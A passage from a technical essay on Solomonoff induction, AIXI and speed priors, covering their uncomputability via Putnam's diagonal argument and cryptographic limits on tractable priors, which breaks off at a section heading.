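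Some of these machines stop writing, so M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x). The missing probability belongs to outputs that stop immediately after x. Solomonoff fixed this by rescaling the two probabilities so that they sum to the probability of x.

If a computer could simulate our world, the simulation is among M's hypotheses. An observer sees only a small part of the world, so, as Lang points out, a hypothesis that predicts what the observer sees must also specify the observer's location in the simulation. This makes the hypothesis longer, but M still includes it.

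### How quickly M learns

Suppose that the data come from a computable random process μ with a description of K bits. Solomonoff's convergence theorem then limits the total error of M's forecasts:

Σ E[(M(0|x) − μ(0|x))² + (M(1|x) − μ(1|x))²] ≤ K · ln 2.

The sum runs over all time steps, x is the data before each step, and E is the average over the data that μ might produce. By the mixture bound, M loses on average at most K bits more than μ over the whole sequence. The average extra loss at each step is at least the squared error in the brackets divided by ln 2, so the sum is at most K · ln 2. For K = 100 this limit is about 69, so M's probability for a 1 is wrong by 0.1 or more on at most about 6,900 steps on average, even if the sequence never ends. Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that on a deterministic sequence, the number of wrong predictions is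 bounded by the length of the shortest program that writes the sequence.

The theorem assumes that nature is computable, which is hard to check. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes a reading of the result that makes no assumption about nature. Any predictor that we could actually use is presumably computable, and so corresponds to one of M's hypotheses. On every sequence, M loses at most K bits more than a computable predictor with a K-bit description, so M succeeds if any usable method does.

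### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an agent that plans with this kind of prior. Its hypotheses are environments written as programs, and it weights them by description length. Write ξ for the resulting mixture. AIXI picks the action with the highest expected total reward, and works out that total by assuming that it will choose in the same way later:

value of a history = max over actions of Σ ξ(percept | history, action) · (reward + value of the longer history).

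A percept is an observation together with a reward, and the sum runs over all possible percepts. Later rewards usually count for less so that the total stays finite. With two actions and two percepts, planning ten steps ahead means comparing 4^10 possible futures, or about a million. A computer could compare that many, but it would need their probabilities from ξ, an intractable prior over all programs.

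### The sequence that defeats a predictor

Putnam published his argument in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. It shows that two assumptions about a predictor contradict each other.

1. Suppose that the predictor learns every computable regularity. On any sequence that some program can write, its probability for the next symbol comes close to 1 and stays there.
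2. Suppose also that the predictor is computable, so a program can work out its forecast after any history.
3. A second program can then write a sequence as follows. At each step it runs the predictor on everything written so far and writes the symbol with the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie.
4. This sequence is computable, so by the first assumption the predictor learns it. Yet the predictor never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2.

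Some programs can only approximate their forecasts, so they can't detect an exact tie. The argument still works because the second program can estimate each forecast to within 0.1 and write the symbol with the lower estimate. The predictor then never gives the actual symbol a probability above 0.6.

For example, suppose a reasoner thinks that the data are tosses of a coin of unknown bias, with a Beta prior where a = b = 1. After n tosses with k ones, the probability of another 1 is (k+1)/(n+2). Before any data this is 1/2, a tie, so the sequence starts with 0. The probability of a 1 is now 1/3, so the next symbol is 1, the less likely one. The probability returns to 1/2, which gives a 0, then falls to 2/5, which gives a 1. The sequence continues as 010101..., the alternating pattern that a reasoner who considers only coins never learns.

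We could try to repair the prior by giving half of the weight to the hypothesis "zeros and ones alternate, starting with 0". The first forecast for a 1 is then 1/4, so the new sequence starts with 1. This refutes the added hypothesis, and the remaining forecasts are those of the old reasoner. The next four forecasts for a 1 are 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/2, so the sequence continues 0, 0, 1, 0. The full sequence is 10 followed by 010101 and so on. We could add that pattern to the prior too, but every repaired prior has a new sequence.

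Every computable prior assigns probability zero to some computable sequence, because it assigns the first n symbols of that sequence a probability of at most 2^-n for every n.

The defeating sequence is also simple and quick to compute. Its program is the predictor's program plus a few instructions, and if the nth forecast takes n^3 steps, writing the first n symbols takes about n^4. A predictor that learns every sequence a program can write within some time limit must therefore run for longer than that limit. Speed priors build in this restriction by penalising slow programs.

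Putnam's argument rules out a usable prior that learns everything computable, but a rich and tractable prior needs only sophisticated models of a world like ours. The argument doesn't show that our world produces the sequences a good predictor misses. Our world could produce them, though, if somebody in it knew the predictor's program and wanted the predictor to fail.

### How far M and AIXI are from computable

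The same argument shows that M is uncomputable. If a program could compute M, another program of some length k could use it to write a sequence in which M gives each symbol a probability of at most 1/2, given the symbols before it. M would then give the first t symbols a probability of at most 2^-t. But that probability must also be at least 2^-k, because M includes the program that writes the sequence. Both bounds cannot hold when t is greater than k.

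*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out how uncomputable M is. An algorithm can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−|p|) to an estimate each time a program p finishes writing x. The estimate never falls and approaches M(x), so M is *lower semicomputable*. But nobody can tell how close the estimate is, because a program that hasn't written x after a million steps may still write it later.

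Forecasts are harder because they are ratios of two such estimates. Suppose the estimates of M(x1) and M(x) are 0.01 and 0.02, so the forecast probability that the next bit is 1 is 1/2. If a program then outputs x0 and raises the estimate of M(x) to 0.04, the forecast drops to 1/4. If later programs raise the estimates to 0.03 and 0.06, the forecast returns to 1/2. The forecast can move in either direction before it converges, but it does eventually converge, so M's forecasts are *limit computable*.

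Sterkenburg proves that no program can approximate these forecasts from below, although a program can approximate M itself that way. If one could, we could compute a sequence by writing ones until the program's rising estimate of the probability of another 1 passed 1/2, then writing a zero, and repeating. The estimate would always pass 1/2 eventually, because M's probability for another 1 approaches 1 if the ones continue forever. M would then give the wrong symbol a probability above 1/2 before every zero in this computable sequence, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

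Logicians rank uncomputable problems in the *arithmetical hierarchy*. Limit-computable problems are the highest that an ordinary program can approach, by revising its answer without knowing when it is final. Problems at the next level up require a program that revises its answers in the same way but can also consult a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will stop.

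Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that AIXI is uncomputable whichever universal machine defines its prior. Their proof adapts Putnam's argument by constructing an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step once it does anything else. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, so AIXI's prior would give it some positive weight w. After enough steps without reward, AIXI's expected future reward (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) would fall below w. But deviating would have an expected reward of at least w, so AIXI would not be choosing the best action, which contradicts its definition.

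Where AIXI sits in the hierarchy depends on details of its definition:

| To be computed | What is possible |
|---|---|
| M(x) | A program can approach it from below |
| M's forecast of the next symbol | A program can converge on it, from either side |
| A nearly best action for AIXI | A program can converge on one |
| An exactly best action for AIXI | A program with a halting oracle can converge on one |
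| A nearly best action under Hutter's older definition, with an infinite horizon | For some universal machines, no program can converge on one |

Exact optimality is harder because of ties. If two actions have the same value, either is optimal, but a finite computation may be unable to show that they are tied. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best avoids this problem. Hutter's older definition has a different problem, because it counts rewards only in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the world continues without further rewards. AIXI chooses the second action under the older definition, but the first under the formula for values given earlier, which also makes AIXI easier to approximate.

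Even the approximable version is of little use to an agent that must act by a deadline, because a program that converges on the right action at some unknown time may recommend the wrong one until long after the deadline.

### Hypotheses written as sentences

Scientific theories are usually sets of sentences rather than programs, but assigning probabilities to sentences does not avoid these results. Putnam wanted a language that could express all of empirical science, with probabilities that a learning machine could use. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, find that these two demands conflict once the language contains arithmetic. They start from Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's framework, in which every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1. Any formula that defined these probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski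 proved impossible. The probabilities therefore lie beyond every level of the hierarchy and are much further from computable than M.

Mercier and colleagues then relax the framework so that the prior must respect only what can be proved. Some of the resulting priors can be defined in arithmetic, but they are still uncomputable. If such a prior were computable, a program could go through all sentences in turn and keep each sentence or its negation, whichever was more probable given those already kept, or either one if their probabilities were too close to tell apart. The sentences it kept would form a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic, which no program can generate, by Rosser's strengthening of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

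### Does any universality survive?

Defenders of M can reply that it comes as close to universality as possible. M belongs to the class of lower semicomputable hypotheses and does nearly as well as every member of it, whereas a mixture over the computable hypotheses falls outside its own class. Sterkenburg doubts that this achieves much, because the point of considering only computable predictors was that people can use them, and nobody can use M's forecasts. If predictors needn't be usable, a plain mixture over all computable probability distributions also learns every computable process, without needing outputs that mysteriously end. Moving to limit-computable predictors doesn't help either, because Putnam's argument applies again with a halting oracle and at every higher level.

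M also depends on the choice of universal machine. Suppose "zeros forever" takes 12 bits on one machine and "ten zeros, then ones forever" takes 30. After ten zeros, the first hypothesis is 2^18 (about 260,000) times as probable as the second. On another universal machine the lengths could be swapped, and a reasoner using it would be just as confident that the next symbol is a 1. This is a version of Nelson Goodman's puzzle about why we expect emeralds to stay green rather than turn out blue after some date.

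The usual answer is the *invariance theorem*. Some program of c bits makes the first machine imitate the second, so switching machines adds at most c bits to the length of any description and to M's total loss. For two ordinary programming languages, c is roughly the size of an interpreter, perhaps tens of thousands of bits. That is small compared with the data a person takes in over a lifetime, but large compared with a few hundred observations. c has no upper limit, because for any sequence one can design a universal machine that outputs it from a one-bit program.

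Leike discusses Markus Müller's attempt to find a natural machine by weighting machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because no stable set of weights exists. We could instead require a short translation to some reference machine, but we would still have to choose the reference machine. The choice matters even more for AIXI, because with a badly chosen machine the agent may never explore enough to correct its prior.

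In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that the standard defences of M undermine each other. M depends on the choice of machine, which defenders excuse because its different versions converge as data accumulate. M is also uncomputable, so they propose computable approximations, for example stopping every program after a fixed time. But these approximations need not converge with one another.

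Two versions of M converge with probability 1 because each gives positive probability to everything the other does. Computable approximations may not converge because, by Putnam's argument, each gives probability zero to its own defeating sequence, while another may give that sequence positive probability. For example, suppose one reasoner is certain that the data are fair coin tosses, and another splits its weight equally between that hypothesis and "zeros forever". After ten zeros, the second gives another zero a probability of 99.95%. The first still gives it 50%, and would do so after a million zeros. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something the other rules out, it also gives positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

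One could require that all acceptable approximations rule out the same things. Neth answers that they would then share an assumption about the world that goes beyond computability, and M was supposed to avoid such assumptions. This is a good objection to M as a neutral starting point for science, but a much weaker one to a rich and tractable prior, which has to make some such assumption anyway. If two approximations both give positive weight to every sequence that can be written within some generous time limit, they will agree in the long run on all of those sequences.

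A defender might also say that M is the reasoner's real prior and that the approximations are only tools for reporting it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since whatever it represents and acts on seems to be computable. Sterkenburg adds that the advice to approximate M is nearly empty, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M for a suitable machine and time limit. The theory of M does not settle the important question of which regularities the approximation favours.

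### What a computable learner loses by being Bayesian

Putnam's argument defeats every computable predictor that always gives a forecast, whether or not it is Bayesian. But some computable learners only have to name the right hypothesis eventually, and they can do something that no Bayesian with a computable prior can.

Suppose all programs are numbered. A sequence is *self-naming* if, for some e, it starts with e ones and a zero, and program e writes exactly that sequence. A learner can correctly identify a program for any self-naming sequence after e + 1 symbols by counting the ones before the first zero.

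No computable prior gives positive probability to every self-naming sequence. Stephen Kleene proved that a program can compute its own number. Given any computable prior, we can therefore write a program that prints as many ones as its own number, then a zero, and from then on whichever symbol the prior gives the lower probability. The output is self-naming, and the prior gives it probability zero.

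The Bayesian is at a disadvantage to the counting learner because a prior must give a probability to every finite string. Some programs stop producing output after a few symbols, and no general method can tell which ones, but the Bayesian still needs a forecast for what follows. The counting learner names program e without checking that it will output anything more. To predict the next symbol, the learner would have to run program e, which might never output one.

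So this disadvantage of being Bayesian arises only among learners that are allowed not to answer. A computable predictor that always gives a forecast, and never gives a symbol probability zero, makes the same forecasts as a Bayesian with a computable prior. That prior assigns each finite string the product of the predictor's successive forecasts for its symbols.

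## What is gained by penalising slow hypotheses?

Solomonoff's prior gives a program the same weight whether it writes its output in a second or in a trillion years. Short programs can be very slow. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that among Turing machines with only five internal states, the one that runs longest before halting takes 47,176,870 steps. If a program's weight also falls with its running time, very slow programs contribute so little that a computer can ignore them, and the prior becomes computable. But an agent using this prior may learn less, and computing the prior may still take far too long.

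### Charging for time

Leonid Levin measured the cost of a computation by adding the length of the program to the logarithm of its running time:

Kt cost = |p| + log2 t(p, x),

where t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to write x. One more bit of program costs as much as a doubling of the running time. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) contrasts this sum with measures that set a fixed time limit and count only the length of programs that meet it.

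The Kt cost is closely tied to *Levin search*, a method for finding answers that are easy to check, such as the factors of a large number. Levin search runs all programs side by side, gives each program p a share 2^(−|p|) of the computing time, checks every output and stops at the first correct one. If p needs t steps to find the answer and check it, the search ends within about 2^|p| · t steps, which is 2 to the power of the Kt cost. This is about 10^15 steps if the best program has 30 bits and needs a million steps, and about 10^36 if it has 100 bits and the same running time.

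In the long run, Levin search is as fast as the best program p up to the factor 2^|p|, which stays constant as the problem instances grow but is exponential in the program's length. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) reduces this factor to 5. Hutter's algorithm searches for proofs that a program solves the problem within some time bound, and spends 80% of its time running the fastest program it has found so far. However, the total time also includes finding the proof, which takes time exponential in the proof's length. The algorithm also needs a problem precise enough for such proofs to exist, which rules out most questions about an unknown world.

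### Two speed priors

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He wanted data that take more than t steps to compute to have total probability proportional to 1/t. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a procedure for sampling data from his prior. The procedure tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes i tosses, it runs a universal machine on random bits with an allowance of 2^i steps, halving the allowance whenever the machine reads another bit. The length of a program p therefore counts twice, since its bits come up with probability 2^(−|p|) and reading them leaves only a fraction 2^(−|p|) of the time.

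Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, call Schmidhuber's prior S_Fast and introduce a variant, S_Kt, that counts length only once. In both sums, p runs over the programs whose output begins with x:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x)

S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x),

where ≈ means equal up to a constant factor. We can think of S_Kt as Solomonoff's prior on a machine that breaks down at a random moment, with probability 1/t of lasting at least t steps.

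Suppose two programs write the same data. One has 20 bits and takes 2^40 steps, about a trillion. The other has 40 bits and takes 2^10 steps, about a thousand. Their weights are:

| Prior | 20 bits, 2^40 steps | 40 bits, 2^10 steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 2^-20 | 2^-40 | About a million to one for the short program |
| S_Kt | 2^-60 | 2^-50 | 1,024 to one for the fast program |
| S_Fast | 2^-80 | 2^-90 | 1,024 to one for the short program |

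Despite its name, S_Fast gives the slow program more weight here. Under S_Kt, a program one bit longer than another gets more weight if it runs in less than half the time, while under S_Fast it must run in less than a quarter of the time.

The programs' relative weights change as the data grow. Suppose the 20-bit program takes n^3 steps to write n symbols, and the 40-bit program takes n steps. The fast program outweighs the slow one after 1,024 symbols under S_Kt, and after about a million under S_Fast. In ordinary Bayesian updating, two hypotheses that both predict every symbol keep their relative weights. Under a speed prior the weights shift because the prior also gives some probability to a program running out of time and its output breaking off, which is more likely for a slow program. Filan and colleagues show that under either prior, if some program writes the sequence within f(n)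 steps, the share of the probability that comes from programs needing much longer than f(n) tends to zero.

### What they learn

Suppose a 100-bit program writes the data and takes n^2 steps for n symbols. After a million symbols it has run for about 2^40 steps, so S_Kt gives the data a probability of at least 2^-140. A reasoner who always bets on the more probable symbol therefore makes at most 140 mistakes. The limit is 100 under M and 240 under S_Fast. After a billion symbols, the limits for the two speed priors are only 20 mistakes higher. So on any sequence that some program writes in polynomial time, a reasoner using either speed prior makes a number of mistakes that grows at most logarithmically with the sequence's length, without having to choose the polynomial in advance.

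For S_Kt, Filan and colleagues also prove a bound for random data. They assume that the data come from a process that is *estimable in polynomial time*, meaning that some polynomial-time program can calculate the probability of any string to within a constant factor. Let L be the expected total loss, over n symbols, of a predictor that knows the true probabilities, where each forecast loses between 0 and 1 unit. A predictor that uses S_Kt then loses on average at most

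2D + 2√(L·D)

units more, where D grows like log n. If L is 10,000 and D is 100, the extra loss is at most 2,200. Since L cannot exceed n, the extra loss per symbol approaches zero. Leike adds that the error of the forecasts, averaged over the steps so far, also tends to zero with probability 1.

The proof constructs a short program that outputs each random string. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each string of n symbols, with each segment's length equal to its string's probability. A program can then specify a string by the binary digits of a point in its segment. A string of probability 2^-50 needs at most about 52 digits, plus a fixed number of bits for the instructions that decode them. Decoding takes polynomial time, so S_Kt gives the string its true probability reduced only by a constant and a polynomial factor.

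Under S_Fast the digits count twice, so this argument guarantees a particular record of n fair coin tosses a probability of only about 2^(−2n), while its true probability is 2^(−n). The bound therefore allows an extra loss of one bit per toss, which makes it useless.

Filan and colleagues suspect that S_Fast predicts random data badly, although the failure of this proof does not show that it does. A rough calculation supports their suspicion. If counting length twice squares the probabilities, the reasoner would treat a coin that favours heads by 2 to 1 as if it favoured heads by 4 to 1, and would forecast heads with a probability of about 80% instead of 67%. It would still bet on the right side, but would be overconfident. This is not a proof, because it ignores running times and how the weight is spread over many programs. Leike reported in his thesis, also from 2016, that no such guarantees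 were known for Schmidhuber's prior on random data, and no later work seems to have settled the question.

It matters less if the world contains no real randomness. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber predicts that if our universe was drawn from his prior, apparently random events such as the decay of a neutron follow a short and fast program that nobody has found yet. He acknowledges that this contradicts mainstream opinion. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) calls the speed prior the most "conservative" of the priors it compares, because a reasoner who uses it treats the best compression found so far as essentially final.

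The guarantee for S_Kt requires that a world's *probabilities* be quick to calculate, so it leaves out some worlds that are quick to simulate. Cooper's puzzle networks, for example, are easy to sample from, but their probabilities are NP-hard to estimate to within a factor of two. A world with hidden causes may have the same problem.

### What they cost to compute

A computer can approximate either prior in phases. In phase i it runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so a program that needs t steps produces its output in phase i if its Kt value, |p| + log₂ t, is at most i. The first k phases take roughly k · 2^(k+1) steps, and everything not yet found adds at most 2^(−k) to S_Fast. The computer can stop once this remainder is small compared with the sum found so far.

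For S_Fast this takes exponential time. A program that copies out n symbols guarantees that S_Fast(x) is at least about 2^(−2n), so about 2n phases are enough. Ignoring smaller factors, a string of 10 symbols takes about a million steps, and one of 50 takes about 10^30.

For S_Kt the same method takes doubly exponential time. There are 2^(k+1) programs of k+1 bits, and each might write x after only the k+1 steps it needs to read its own bits. Each would then have weight 2^(−k−1)/(k+1), so together they could add 1/(k+1) to the sum. This remainder shrinks so slowly that the computer needs about 2^n phases, which means on the order of 2^1024 steps for a string of 10 symbols.

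Both computations are faster when some program p writes the data in polynomial time, because p raises the sum and lets the computation stop earlier. In that case, computing S_Kt takes exponential time. Computing S_Fast takes about 2^(2|p|) · t steps, with further polynomial factors because a forecast must also estimate the probability of the symbol that p does not write. Filan and colleagues rightly describe this as polynomial time, since the program's length stays fixed as the data grow. But if p has 100 bits, the factor 2^(2|p|) is about 10^60. Such a computation is only weakly feasible in Kosoy's sense. *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (2023) makes the related criticism that the speed prior probably shares a problem with Solomonoff's prior, which is that there is no known way to search the space of Turing machines effectively.

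Simply cutting the search short loses the guarantees. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) fixes the length of the programs and limits their running time to a small polynomial, but the result is not guaranteed to come close to the speed prior.

### Why no algorithm can do it in polynomial time

Filan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute either speed prior, or even approximate it, in polynomial time for all strings. They adapt Putnam's argument, which goes as follows for S_Kt.

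1. Suppose that some program estimates S_Kt(x) to within 10%, in time polynomial in the length of x.
2. The defeating sequence, which always continues with the symbol that has the lower estimate, or with 1 if there is a tie, takes only two estimates per symbol. It is therefore computable in polynomial time.
3. The loss bound therefore applies to this sequence. Replacing S_Kt by an estimate that is at most 10% too low raises D by at most about 0.1, so a predictor that bets on the symbol with the higher estimate, and on 0 if there is a tie, should make only about log n mistakes in n steps, up to a constant factor.
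4. But this predictor is wrong at every step, which contradicts the bound when n is large.

The proof also works for S_Fast, because it only needs a bound for deterministic sequences. Unlike the results on NP-hardness, it doesn't rely on any unproved conjecture. But the true computation time could still lie anywhere between just above polynomial and the exponential or doubly exponential times given above.

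A predictor can avoid this argument by fixing a time limit for its hypotheses in advance. Filan and colleagues describe one that Vladimir Vovk proposed in 1989. It runs in polynomial time and learns processes whose probabilities a program can calculate within the chosen time limit. After n symbols of data, it considers only programs up to a length that grows like log n. If that length is 5 · log2 n bits, there are only about n^5 programs to consider. But the predictor considers a 100-bit program only after about a million symbols, when there are about 10^30 candidates. The running time is polynomial in the amount of data only because the data needed before a program is considered grows exponentially with the program's length.

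### Bounded resources for an agent

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which sets out Hutter's theory of AIXI, also considers agents with a time limit. One option is to keep AIXI's way of planning but restrict its mixture to environments whose programs have at most l bits and run within t steps. With l = 100, evaluating this mixture means running about 2^100 programs. The agent must also compare every possible future up to its planning horizon. In chess, it is guaranteed only to play at least as well as programs that search all continuations by brute force, which play badly within any reasonable time.

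AIXItl avoids this by searching through policies instead of environments. Each candidate policy is a program that suggests an action and also claims how much future reward it will earn, where AIXI's prior defines the expected reward. A program could win by exaggerating, so AIXItl accepts only programs with a proof that they never claim too much. It works like this:

1. Before acting, go through all possible proofs up to a chosen length, and keep each program of at most l bits that some proof shows to be honest.
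2. At every step, run each of these programs for at most t steps. A program that doesn't finish in time counts as claiming zero.
3. Take the action suggested by the program with the highest claim.

Hutter proves that AIXItl always claims at least as much reward as any program that meets these limits. Its time per action is proportional to 2^l · t, which is about 10^36 steps when l is 100 and t is a million. Checking proofs of up to m bits beforehand takes time proportional to m^2 · 2^m. Hutter expects this to be much larger still, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

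*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) proposes agents that stop calculating only when an action is due, instead of stopping each candidate environment after a fixed time. This lets them try more programs before a deadline, but the number of programs still doubles with each extra bit of length.

AIXItl's guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it concerns claimed reward. If a program acts well but no short proof justifies a high claim, AIXItl won't select it. The agent may also switch programs from one step to the next, so a program has to continue plans that another one began. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through.

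## Does cryptography rule out a rich and tractable prior?

The sequence that defeats a polynomial-time version of a speed prior depends on that version's own program, so a world like ours might never produce it. Cryptography poses a more serious problem. If modern encryption is secure, some short, fast programs generate sequences that no efficient predictor can learn, and writing these programs requires no knowledge of the predictors.

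### Easy to compute, hard to undo

A computer can multiply two 1,000-bit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. A *one-way function* f is likewise easy to compute but hard to invert. A polynomial-time algorithm can compute f(x) from x. But if x is chosen at random, every polynomial-time algorithm that receives only f(x), even one that uses randomness, has little chance of finding any input with that output. Its chance must fall faster than 1/n, 1/n^2 and every other inverse power of the input length n.

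Being one-way is more demanding than being NP-hard, because a one-way function has to be hard to invert on typical inputs, not only the worst ones. Liu and Pass (2020) point out in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* that private-key encryption, digital signatures and many other cryptographic tools exist if and only if one-way functions do. The main candidates rely on factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems, and a large quantum computer could break the first two. A proof that any function is one-way would also show that P ≠ NP. Nobody has found such a proof, so everything below that assumes one-way functions is conditional.

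A *pseudorandom generator* is a fast deterministic algorithm G that stretches a short random seed s into a longer string G(s). Every efficient test must accept G(s) almost exactly as often as it accepts a truly random string of the same length. An algorithm that output its seed twice would fail, because a test could check whether the two halves match.

Liu and Pass describe a standard way to build a generator. Suppose f is one-way and maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. The generator takes a random seed s and a random set h of positions in s. It outputs f(s), h, and one more bit, which records whether s has an even or odd number of ones at those positions. The output is one bit longer than the input, which consists of s and h. f(s) and h are perfectly random because f only reshuffles the strings. Together they determine the last bit, but Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved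 that an algorithm that guessed it from them noticeably better than chance could be turned into one that inverts f. Repeating the step and releasing one new bit each time stretches the seed to any polynomial length. A more complicated construction works for every one-way function, so generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

### A sequence that no efficient predictor can learn

Suppose a prior covers every process that a fast program can generate and weights each by its description length. The following argument shows that no efficient predictor comes close to the ideal Bayesian who uses this prior.

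1. Take a generator whose program has c bits and whose seeds have n bits. For each seed s, the class contains the hypothesis "the data are G(s)", with weight of about 2^(−c−n).
2. Nature picks a seed at random and shows the output one bit at a time. By the mixture bound, the ideal Bayesian makes at most about c + n mistakes.
3. Suppose that an efficient predictor does nearly as well, making at most (c+n)^3 mistakes. On an output of 4 · (c+n)^3 bits, it is right at least three quarters of the time.
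4. On real coin tosses, no predictor has more than a minute chance of being right that often.
5. So "run the predictor and accept if it is right three quarters of the time" is an efficient test that tells the generator's output from coin tosses. By definition, no such test exists.

The argument works for any polynomial limit on the mistakes, not just the third power in step 3, because a generator can produce an output long enough for the contradiction.

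With a 128-bit seed, a Bayesian who knows the generator starts with 2^128 possible seeds, and each bit of data eliminates about half of those that remain. After 148 bits, the chance that any wrong seed survives is about one in a million. Over a million bits of data, the Bayesian makes about 64 mistakes, nearly all within the first 128 bits, while an efficient predictor makes about 500,000. The Bayesian's total log loss is about 128 bits, and the efficient predictor's is about a million.

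We could test every seed, but at 10^18 seeds a second this would take about ten trillion years. In Kosoy's terms, prediction from this class is weakly feasible, but if one-way functions exist it isn't strongly feasible. Penalising slow programs doesn't help, because the generator is fast. If it needs 2^30 steps to write its million bits, a speed prior that uses the logarithm of running time penalises it by only 30 extra bits.

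### What if one-way functions do not exist?

In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved a converse, which Liu and Pass summarise. *Universal extrapolation* is the task of continuing the output of any polynomial-time random process so that each continuation has nearly its correct probability given the output so far. An efficient algorithm can do this if and only if one-way functions do not exist.

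The absence of one-way functions would be enough because forecasting can be reduced to inverting a function that is easy to compute. This function is the process itself, which turns a string of coin tosses into data. Suppose the process uses three tosses, and three of the eight possible strings would have produced the data so far. If two of these three produce a 1 next, the correct forecast for a 1 is 2/3. An algorithm that picks one of the three at random, reruns the process and reads off the next symbol will give a 1 with exactly this probability. To pick one, it has to invert the function by going from the data back to the tosses. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby had shown that if efficient algorithms can always find some matching input, they can also find one that is nearly uniformly random among all the matches.

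If the first coin tosses choose the program, as in Solomonoff's prior but with a time limit, one algorithm would produce nearly ideal Bayesian forecasts for typical data from every fast process with a short description. In *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026), Chakraborty, Hulett and colleagues note Impagliazzo's companion result that estimating the probability of a given process producing a given output is also possible exactly when one-way functions do not exist.

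Even without one-way functions, some NP problems could be hard on typical inputs. Impagliazzo called a world like this *Pessiland*. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima proved in 2023 that a learner in Pessiland could still learn to predict arbitrary sequences from time-bounded processes. Efficient learning can therefore be possible even when some NP problems are hard on typical inputs, as long as one-way functions don't exist.

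### Finding the shortest fast program

One question about a prior that favours short, fast hypotheses is how short the best hypothesis is. The *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that writes x within t steps. Unlike the version without a time limit, it is computable, since one can run all programs in order of length for t steps each, but this search takes exponential time.

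Liu and Pass prove that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is slightly hard to compute on average, for any polynomial time limit t a little above the length of x. "Slightly hard" means that for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm is wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of the strings of length n.

This is surprising because the trivial method of always answering with the string's length is nearly right for most strings. Most strings have no pattern, and only about one in a million 1,000-bit strings has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself. Liu and Pass show that doing even slightly better than this method on random strings is enough to break every one-way function.

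The proof reduces finding short programs to inverting a function. The function takes a number k and a string of bits, runs the first k bits as a program for t steps, and outputs k together with whatever the program wrote. An algorithm that can invert this function can compute K^t(x) by looking for an input that gives (1, x), then (2, x), and so on, until it finds one. So if K^t is hard to compute on average, the function is hard enough to invert that a one-way function can be built from it.

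In the other direction, suppose a 5,000-bit pseudorandom generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits. A fast program of about 5,128 bits can produce that output, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than a million bits. Computing K^t would therefore distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses. But the generator's outputs are such a tiny share of all million-bit strings that an algorithm could be wrong about every one of them and still be right about almost all strings. Liu and Pass avoid this problem by using a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and preserves nearly all the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm that makes very few errors must be right about many of them.

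A short description need not make a sequence predictable, either. Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues (2024), in *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension*, compare two measures of how much information an infinite sequence contains per symbol. One is the length of the shortest fast program that outputs an initial segment of the sequence, divided by the segment's length. The other depends on how well a polynomial-time gambler can do betting on each next symbol. The two measures agree for every sequence when time is unlimited, and also when memory is limited instead of time. But if one-way functions exist, the polynomial-time measures differ for some sequences, and the gap can be arbitrarily close to 1, the largest possible value. Initial segments of such a sequence have fast programs far shorter than the segments themselves, yet efficient gamblers can hardly profit from betting on it.

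*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* presents a positive theorem under the opposite assumption, that an efficient algorithm can estimate program lengths for every string. The estimate must be at least the length of the string's shortest program, however slow, and at most K^t plus a small logarithmic term. A learner can then carry out a time-bounded form of Solomonoff's induction, given only the data and limits on the source's description length and running time. Its forecast distributions are within a chosen distance ε of the truth, except in a fraction δ of cases.

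The learner treats the distant past as a reference text that candidate programs may consult, and conditions only on a short stretch of recent data, because conditioning on the whole past at once could take exponential time. It also needs a lot of data. For a source of 1,000 bits, with ε and δ both 0.1 and one bit per observation, unrestricted Solomonoff induction needs on the order of a million observations. The proven bound for the time-bounded learner is on the order of 10^14, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem's assumption would also imply that one-way functions don't exist, so the theorem can't be used to avoid the cryptographic argument.

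### Would a less ambitious learner succeed?

Perhaps forecasting whole sequences is simply too much to ask. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* ranks five learning goals by difficulty:
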